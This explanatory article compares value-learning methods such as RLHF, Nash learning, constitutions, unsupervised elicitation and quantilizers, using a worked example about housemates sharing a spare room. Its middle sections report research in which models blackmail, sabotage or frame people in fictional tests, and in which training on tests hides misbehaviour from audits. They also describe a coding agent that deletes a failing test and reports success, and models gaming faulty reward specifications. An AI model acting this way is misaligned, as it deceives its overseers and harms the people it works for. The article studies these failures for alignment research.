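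*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines what is lost by imposing such conditions anyway, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the problem when the distance between answers can be measured. Respecting unanimity is an easy condition to accept, but it gives no guidance when raters disagree, which is when developers most need a rule.

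### Nash learning and preference cycles

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the reward function. Their preference model takes two answers and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. Training then looks for a policy, here a way of choosing answers, that no other policy beats more than half the time:

best policy = the π that maximises [the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)]

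This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in a game where neither player can do better by changing hers alone.

The difference from RLHF is clearest when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a user asks for one book to read, and the chatbot can suggest a novel, a history or a memoir. Raters fall into three groups:

- 40% rank them novel, history, memoir.
- 35% rank them history, memoir, novel.
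- 25% rank them memoir, novel, history.

The novel beats the history by 65% to 35%, the history beats the memoir by 75% to 25%, and the memoir beats the novel by 60% to 40%. Although each rater is consistent, the group's preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The Borda counts are 52.5% for the novel, 55% for the history and 42.5% for the memoir. RLHF therefore pushes the chatbot towards always suggesting the history, although 65% of raters prefer the novel to it.

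Nash learning mixes the three books. In a cycle like this one, each book's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The history beats the memoir by 50 points, the memoir beats the novel by 20 and the novel beats the history by 30, so the chatbot suggests the novel 50% of the time, the history 20% and the memoir 30%. Against a rival that always suggests the novel, the chatbot wins 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.3 × 60% = 50% of comparisons. It also wins 50% against a rival that always suggests either of the other books, so no rival can expect to win more than half the comparisons.

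Nash learning is also less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the raters. In an example by Munos and colleagues with three nearly equal groups, a tiny shift in the groups' sizes makes RLHF switch completely from one answer to another, while Nash learning only slightly adjusts its mixture of answers. In practice, they train a chatbot against a blend of itself and its original version. In a summarisation test judged by another AI model, one Nash-trained version won about 60% of comparisons with an RLHF version, though Munos and colleagues say they didn't intend the test to show that either method was better.

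Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion in the table above, but it doesn't always give a mix of answers when people disagree. If one answer beats every other by even a small majority, the ideal Nash policy always gives that answer. The woman who is resigning would always get the blunt reply, which two raters in five like least, whereas RLHF would choose the compromise. Nash learning's standard is success in majority contests. Someone has to choose that standard over breadth of support, and also choose the raters, since a different mix of people would produce different majorities.

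### Written principles

Human raters don't have to judge every answer. In Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, people write down principles and an AI system judges how well answers follow them (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). The standard is then the written principles and the AI's interpretation of them. Disagreement remains, because people still have to agree on the principles and decide what to do when two of them conflict. Moral Graph Elicitation is one way to collect principles from the public.

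Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on explanation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the document is meant to teach Claude how to think, not just what to do. Askell and Carlsmith use human concepts by default, partly because Claude learned from human text. A word like "honest" therefore gets much of its meaning from how people already use it.

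Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether including reasons improves training. They put Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach a goal. Without extra training, it misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then trained it on different sets of written examples.

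| Extra training | Size of dataset | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

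The last dataset contains no situations like those in the test. In it, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Claude wrote the answers, then revised each one to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

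These results are good evidence that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples of good conduct do. But nearly everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't blackmail people, so the tests had a clear right answer. They don't show how a model trained this way handles questions its users disagree about. Since Claude also did the revising, any systematic misreading of the constitution on its part would have entered the training data.

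### Labels that fit together

Another method uses neither raters nor written rules to label the examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a language model that has learned only from a large body of text. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels with a high value of

α × [sum over all examples of ln P(label, given all the other labels)] − [number of contradictions]

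The first part, weighted by α, rewards labels that the model can predict from one another. The second part penalises inconsistency, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps the changes that raise the total.

For example, take four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Claims 2 and 4 are logically consistent with each other, but so are claims 1 and 3. This is the minus-sign problem from inverse reinforcement learning again. The model breaks the tie by assigning a higher joint probability to claims 2 and 4, based on what it has learned about the word "harmless".

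The method worked well on several standard tests. After training on its own labels, a model judged the truth of answers with 90.9% accuracy and solutions to maths problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 92.0% and 78.1% after training on correct labels. It chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% after training on individual people's labels. In this last test, the majority vote of four people counted as the correct answer, so accuracy meant agreement with the majority.

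Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. When scored by another reward model, it matched on average an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

The standard in this method is whichever concept is most natural to the model for the task. Wen and colleagues tested the algorithm on an invented reader who likes poems only if they mention the sun. When asked which poem is better, it predicted this reader's preferences no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, showing that methods of this kind succeed when the original model's predictions closely approximate the process that produced the data. They can recover views that are common in the model's training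 text, but they cannot discover an unusual person's tastes. People still have to write the principles and check how the model interprets them.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods, including one that needs less compute and produces labels about as accurate as those of Wen and colleagues. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On a mixed set of maths solutions and political value claims, the methods were about as confident in their labels for the political claims as for the maths. A system that doesn't detect when a question has no agreed answer will treat the most prominent view in its training text as a fact.

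### When feedback rewards the wrong thing

Some failures remain even if all the raters share a standard. People often judge a step by where it seems to lead. In an early RLHF experiment, raters compared short clips of an AI playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to get a key. They preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key, and the AI learned to climb the ladder and stay there.

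Van Roy shows how a small error of this kind can ruin the result. Suppose the player wanders for 100 steps with no reward, spends one step on the ladder for −1, collects treasure for +20 in the next step and starts again. This earns an average of about 0.19 points per step. If the reward model mistakenly gives the ladder +1 instead of −1, the whole trip scores about 0.21 per step, but standing on the ladder scores 1 per step. The player therefore stays on the ladder and actually loses 1 point per step. Van Roy suggests also modelling how much a rater values the place where a clip ends, so that training can separate what the rater expects to happen next from what has already happened.

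Raters also overlook problems in a model's work. Suppose a coding agent can either report that one test failed or delete the test and report that everything passed. A rater who sees only the reports may prefer the second, and the reward model will then learn to score it higher. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier research in which RLHF made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

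Replacing the raters doesn't necessarily stop a method from favouring answers that please people. Canavan and colleagues gave their methods pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a note that a character in the prompt agreed with one of them. The note was equally likely to support the right or the wrong solution, but it lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

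A reward model can also fail in situations unlike those its raters saw. When Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to select training examples for their blackmail tests, the results were worse than when another AI selected them by checking that the assistant had behaved well. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations. Nearly all of Claude 4's earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without the tools an agent uses to act.

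Finally, a model can learn to do well on a test without learning the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Training on situations similar to the blackmail tests improved Claude's results on those tests but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can make misbehaviour harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. They also say their own methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards elsewhere in its training.

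The separate audits exposed the problem because the auditors could recognise bad behaviour. Canavan and colleagues point out that unsupervised methods are most useful where people can't, such as in finding an AI's illegal acts that humans would overlook. If a method fails there, people may not notice until the harm is done.

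## The approaches compared on one case

In this invented case, Ana, Ben and Cleo share a house and ask an AI to decide how to use the spare room. The table shows how much each person values three plans, on their own scale from 0 for their worst plan to 1 for their best. The numbers were chosen so that the approaches disagree.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total with equal units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
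| Study | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Guest room | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Music room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the AI adds up the numbers as they stand, it picks the guest room, which is nobody's first choice. But adding them this way assumes that everyone's numbers are in the same units, as it did for Adam and Eve.

As with Eve's worse chore, an option that nobody is considering can change the result. Suppose the AI adds a plan, which nobody wants, to store the landlord's furniture in the room. Ana and Ben dislike this as much as the music room, but for Cleo it is as far below the study as the study is below the music room. On her new 0-to-1 scale, the study is worth 0.5 and the guest room 0.85. The study now beats the guest room by 2.5 to 2.25.

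### Settling on an exchange rate

Suppose Ana and Ben already share a scale and Cleo has just moved in, so only her utilities need converting. Let c be the number that multiplies Cleo's utilities to convert them to the shared scale. The total utility is then 2 for the study, 1.4 + 0.7c for the guest room and c for the music room. The study has the highest total if c is below 0.857, the music room if c is above 4.67, and the guest room in between.

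Ana and Ben start at 0.5 and Cleo starts at 2. If Ana and Ben close 1/8 of the gap each round and Cleo closes 2/8, they meet at 1 and get a guest room. If Ana and Ben close only 1/16 and Cleo closes 7/16, they meet at 0.69 and get a study. Narens and Skyrms allow people to stop negotiating when they are close enough, and in both cases three rounds put everyone on the same side of 0.857.

If the housemates instead average their three opinions, c is 1 and the guest room wins. But the result depends on the direction of the conversion, as it did for Adam and Eve. Expressed as rates for converting Ana's units into Cleo's, the same opinions are 2, 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.5, which is equivalent to a c of 0.67, so the study wins.

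People can also benefit from lying, though not equally. At the first pair of speeds, Ana and Ben can get their study by opening at 0.25 instead of 0.5, while Cleo would have to open above 13 to get her music room.

Nash's bargaining solution needs no exchange rate. If the room would otherwise stay empty, which everyone values at 0, it selects the guest room whatever Cleo's unit is, because each of the other two plans gives somebody a gain of 0, which makes the product of the gains 0. But if Ana and Ben already use the room as a study, no plan makes all three better off, so the room remains a study.

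A house rule could also decide what the room becomes. Under majority rule it becomes a study, and under a rule that nobody gets their last choice it becomes a guest room. An AI that follows social norms would apply whichever rule the house already uses, even if Ana and Ben set it before Cleo arrived.

### Keeping both exchange rates in play

The AI could treat rates of 0.5 and 2 as equally likely instead of settling on one. In Ana's units, Cleo's utilities are then multiplied by 1.25 on average, so the guest room scores higher than the study, 2.275 to 2. In Cleo's units, Ana's and Ben's utilities are multiplied by either 2 or 0.5, which also averages 1.25, so the study scores higher than the guest room, 2.5 to 2.45.

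The AI's beliefs are the same in both calculations. Using Ana's units gives more influence to the possibility that Cleo has a lot at stake, because Cleo's utilities are large numbers in that case. Using Cleo's units gives more influence to the possibility that she has little at stake, because in that case Ana's and Ben's utilities are the large numbers.

The AI may also waste time looking for the right rate. In Ana's units, it would get 2 from the study if it learned that c was 0.5, and 2.8 from the guest room if it learned that c was 2. The average is 2.4, so by its own calculation, learning c first is worth up to 0.125 more than deciding now. If exchange rates are conventions, there is no right rate to find, although the AI's questions might prompt the housemates to agree on one.

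### If Cleo's values would change

Suppose Cleo would get used to a study and, after living with one for a year, would value it at 0.8 on her present scale, while nobody's other values would change. If the AI applies Pettigrew's rule to Cleo and gives half the weight to her later self, the study is worth 0.4 to her. With equal units, the study then beats the guest room by 2.4 to 2.1. It wins whenever her later self gets more than 1/8 of the weight.

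The calculation gives the same result whether Cleo discovers that she likes a quiet house or gives up hope of a music room. If the AI chooses the guest room, nobody can check the forecast that the calculation relies on.

### Asking for comparisons

With human feedback, the housemates only compare the plans two at a time. If they always choose according to the table, the study beats both other plans by two votes to one. Its Borda count is 67%, compared with 50% for the guest room and 33% for the music room. Majority voting, RLHF with freely adjustable scores and Nash learning would therefore all pick the study.

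With the study instead of the guest room, Ana and Ben each gain 0.3 and Cleo loses 0.7, but each of them still gets one vote.

If the housemates chose less consistently, their choices could reveal how strong their preferences are. Suppose they choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utilities in the table as scores. Ana and Ben would each prefer the study to the guest room 57% of the time, but Cleo would prefer it only 33% of the time. The guest room would win 50.6% of these comparisons and have the highest Borda count. Detecting so small a lead would take tens of thousands of comparisons. The lead would reflect strength of preference only if the same difference in utility made everyone equally consistent, so that Cleo's greater consistency came from caring more and not from being more decisive.

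The AI could instead learn the spread of opinions about each plan and judge the plan by its least satisfied user. This favours the guest room, whose lowest score is 0.7, compared with 0 for each of the other two plans.

### A mistake that everyone shares

A fourth plan is to knock down the wall between the spare room and the sitting room, even though that wall holds up the ceiling. The larger room would have space for a desk, a sofa bed and a piano, so the AI predicts that all three housemates would value the plan at 1, for a total of 3.

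This mistake happens at every exchange rate between the housemates, because the plan appears to give everyone as much as their favourite. The plan has the highest total for every positive c, and the highest average in both Ana's and Cleo's units. Even if Cleo's later self gets all the weight, the study is worth only 2.8. The housemates may all prefer the plan in comparisons too, if they also don't know what the wall is for.

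Current AI systems exploit faulty scores. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models had the lowest.

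A quantilizer is designed for this kind of error. Suppose 30% of households with a similar room make it a study, 60% a guest room and 9% a music room, while 1% knock down a wall like this one. The table shows what a quantilizer would do with these shares as its base distribution and the totals above as its proxy.

| Setting | Study | Guest room | Music room | Wall | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
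| q = 100% (imitation) | 30% | 60% | 9% | 1% | 1.98 |
| q = 50% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 2% | 2.12 |
| q = 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 2.19 |
| q = 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 |

A maximiser always knocks down the wall. The quantilizer does so 10% of the time with q = 10% and 2% of the time with q = 50%. Someone who saw only the last column would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* cautions that doing so seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

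Even a q of 50% may be too low. If a collapsed ceiling counts as −10.8 or worse in the proxy's units, the housemates do better on average if the AI imitates other households. A value of −10.8 is only about five times as bad as the guest room is good.

The quantilizer also doesn't settle the disagreement between the housemates. It picks the guest room because its proxy uses equal units. If c were 0.5, a quantilizer with q = 10% would pick the study 90% of the time and still knock down the wall 10% of the time.

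Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores:

- A car had to reach a finish line but scored points for being further to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forwards but scored points for leaning forwards. The maximiser leaned until it fell over.
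- A pinball player had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximiser trapped the ball.

The quantilizers learned from the human attempts at each task that had the highest proxy scores. They beat the maximiser on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 1% did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied, but Carey points out that the guarantee covers an ideal quantilizer, whereas these had only samples of human play and approximate models trained on them. The tests support quantilizing as protection against a bad proxy, but they don't show that it reliably improves on the people it learns from.

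### Which inputs the recursive version would learn

An ordinary quantilizer would go on misjudging the wall until somebody corrected its proxy. In Demski's recursive scheme, people supply the first standards and later systems can replace them. For the spare room, the inputs would change as follows:

- **Scores for plans.** The designers write the first value function, which might use equal units and overlook the ceiling. Later value functions come from systems selected partly on comments by the housemates and a builder.
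- **Ordinary plans.** The designers provide the first base distribution of question-answering systems. Later systems propose new base distributions, and can learn from a builder which renovations are normal.
- **The setting for q.** The designers fix it, or a third system supplies it.
- **The meaning of comments.** After the literal first round, later systems can learn from Ben that when he says a plan is "interesting", he usually means that he dislikes it.

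Suppose the builder reviews how a system reached its answer and notes that it never checked what the wall was holding up. A system that learns the general lesson from this will also check for pipes and wiring. The correction works because the builder knows something about the house that the system missed, and anyone who doubts her can inspect the beams.

Comments about the exchange rate, by contrast, can't be checked against any fact, even if later systems become very good at understanding them. Ana and Ben may comment that Cleo exaggerates, and Cleo may comment that they always outvote her. If the first value function counts every comment equally, Ana and Ben together have twice as much influence as Cleo, and the process may settle on 0.5. If it gives extra weight to the person in the minority, the process may settle on 2. The learned rate therefore still depends on whoever decided how to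 weigh the first comments.

### What each approach needs and what it can correct

The approaches differ in which mistakes they can fix after people have set them up.

| Approach | What people must supply | What it can correct later | Typical failure | How far tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Utilities, opening exchange rates and willingness to yield | The rate, if someone reopens the question | Stubborn or dishonest people gain | Proofs, but little evidence from real negotiations |
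| Social norms | A community whose approval the AI can read | Its conduct, as approval changes | It copies unjust norms | A trial with 500 people; naming games between AI agents |
| Averages over time | Each self's utilities on one scale, and weights | Forecasts of later values | It favours changing people to suit the outcome | Worked examples |
| Probability distributions | Candidate functions, starting probabilities, a common unit and a model of human error | The probabilities, but not the list of candidates | It becomes confident in a false candidate | Proofs, simulations and sets of real ratings |
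| Quantilizers | A proxy, a trusted base distribution and q | Nothing, unless people change the inputs | A small q makes rare disasters likely | Proofs, three simulated tasks and experiments with related methods |
| Recursive quantilizers | A first value function, a first base distribution and feedback | Its standards, its base distributions and its reading of feedback | Early errors spread to later rounds | Only on paper |
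| Human feedback | Raters and a rule for combining their answers | Its scores, after new ratings and more training | It rewards what looks good to most raters | Wide use in chatbots, mostly judged by skills |

The approach that promises to correct the most has been tested the least. Human feedback has been tested by far the most, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers in practice study how well RLHF improves particular skills, not how closely a model matches particular values. *Lecture 8*, from the textbook's website, calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". In the spare room case, a reward model could predict every vote correctly, and we still wouldn't know whether the study was the right choice for the room.

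### Saarinen's criteria and ranking

Saarinen's survey, *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, judges three of these approaches by two criteria. The first is improvement, which requires a method to move values in a better direction over time. The second is openness to revision, which requires that it never treat any set of values as final. Saarinen also considers how easy each approach would be to build, but doubts that this should count for much.

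Saarinen ranked Demski's recursive quantilizers first, Narens and Skyrms's conventions second and Pettigrew's averages third. He put Demski's scheme first because each layer of systems vets the next and people can always add another layer. Conventions can change when people's opinions do, but nothing pushes those changes in a good direction. Pettigrew's rule has the same weakness, and it gives weight to a person's future values even if she is going to become authoritarian or closed-minded. Saarinen credited only Narens and Skyrms with addressing interpersonal comparison, and suggested building a recursive quantilizer that also addresses it.

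The ranking assumes that each layer improves on the last, which Demski hoped for but could not show. The wall shows how much improvement the scheme would need. Take a simplified version in which each round passes on a set of plans, and a randomly drawn judge quantilizes them to produce the next set. A judge who doesn't know about the ceiling ranks the wall first and multiplies its share by 1/q. A judge who does know ranks it last and removes it. If a fraction p of the judges know, one round changes the wall's average share from x to

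(1 − p) × x/q

as long as x is below q. The risk therefore shrinks only if p is greater than 1 − q. Suppose 80% of the judges know about the ceiling. With q = 50%, the wall's share falls by 60% each round, but with q = 10%, the same judges let it double. It isn't enough for most judges to be right. The harder each round optimises, the fewer ignorant judges it can tolerate.

Saarinen counts on the share of good judges rising from round to round. That might happen, but the systems choosing the next judges may have the same blind spot. *Embedded Agency* raises the further problem that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. If a third system supplies q, it may choose a smaller value because that raises the score.

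The comparison also gives Demski's scheme an advantage over the other two. Saarinen says the scheme will behave well if its human operators have instilled some standard of desirable behaviour at the start. With a similar standard, Pettigrew's rule could exclude the authoritarian future self, and a convention could exclude agreements that harm outsiders. Much of the difference in safety may come from this standard rather than from the layers.

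Openness to revision is also harder to achieve than the ranking suggests. In a reply to a commenter, Saarinen described the scheme's equilibrium as the level where further justification makes no meaningful difference. In the survey he compared it to infinity, which stays the same size when you add one. But if another layer of justification changes nothing, being able to add one doesn't make the system open to revision. Another layer wouldn't change a system that had settled on always ignoring Cleo, either. To change that, the housemates would have to add new feedback and rerun the process from the beginning, or rely on a half-trained system to accept correction.

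Saarinen writes that he has more faith in turning Demski's model into code than in coding the others, but he later calls Narens and Skyrms's model more tractable than Demski's as it stands. The later remark seems right for the spare room, because a few lines of code can simulate the negotiation over c, while Demski's recursive scheme needs systems that can already judge one another's reasoning.

His ranking is therefore best read as ranking the approaches by how ambitious they are. Demski's approach is the only one of the three meant to improve its own standards, and Saarinen planned to test whether it would work.

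### The planned experiment

The survey described plans for a small experiment on how well each framework produces good behaviour while remaining uncertain about values, with results to follow in the next post. No results appear to have been published. Saarinen's profile on the forum LessWrong lists only the survey, and his CV, last updated in March 2026, still describes the implementation and experiments as in progress. His master's thesis, from June 2025, was about the limits of Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of learning.

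Demski has moved on from quantilizers too. None of the later titles in his sequence *Pointing at Normativity* mentions them. Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed his original proposal as a conceptual target for alignment, as part of an effort to provide something like peer review for Alignment Forum posts. Such a review can find gaps in an argument but can't measure how errors spread from one round to the next.

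Anyone who ran Saarinen's experiment would have to decide how to score good behaviour without a ground truth. In the spare room case, it might help to separate questions whose answers can be checked from those whose answers can't. Researchers could hide a flaw like the supporting wall in some of the plans, tell a few of the simulated judges about it, and count how many rounds each method took to stop choosing those plans. They could also change Cleo's feedback halfway through and see whether each method responded. For the exchange rate, they couldn't mark any room as correct, but they could report how often each method chose each room and how much the result depended on who spoke first or yielded least.
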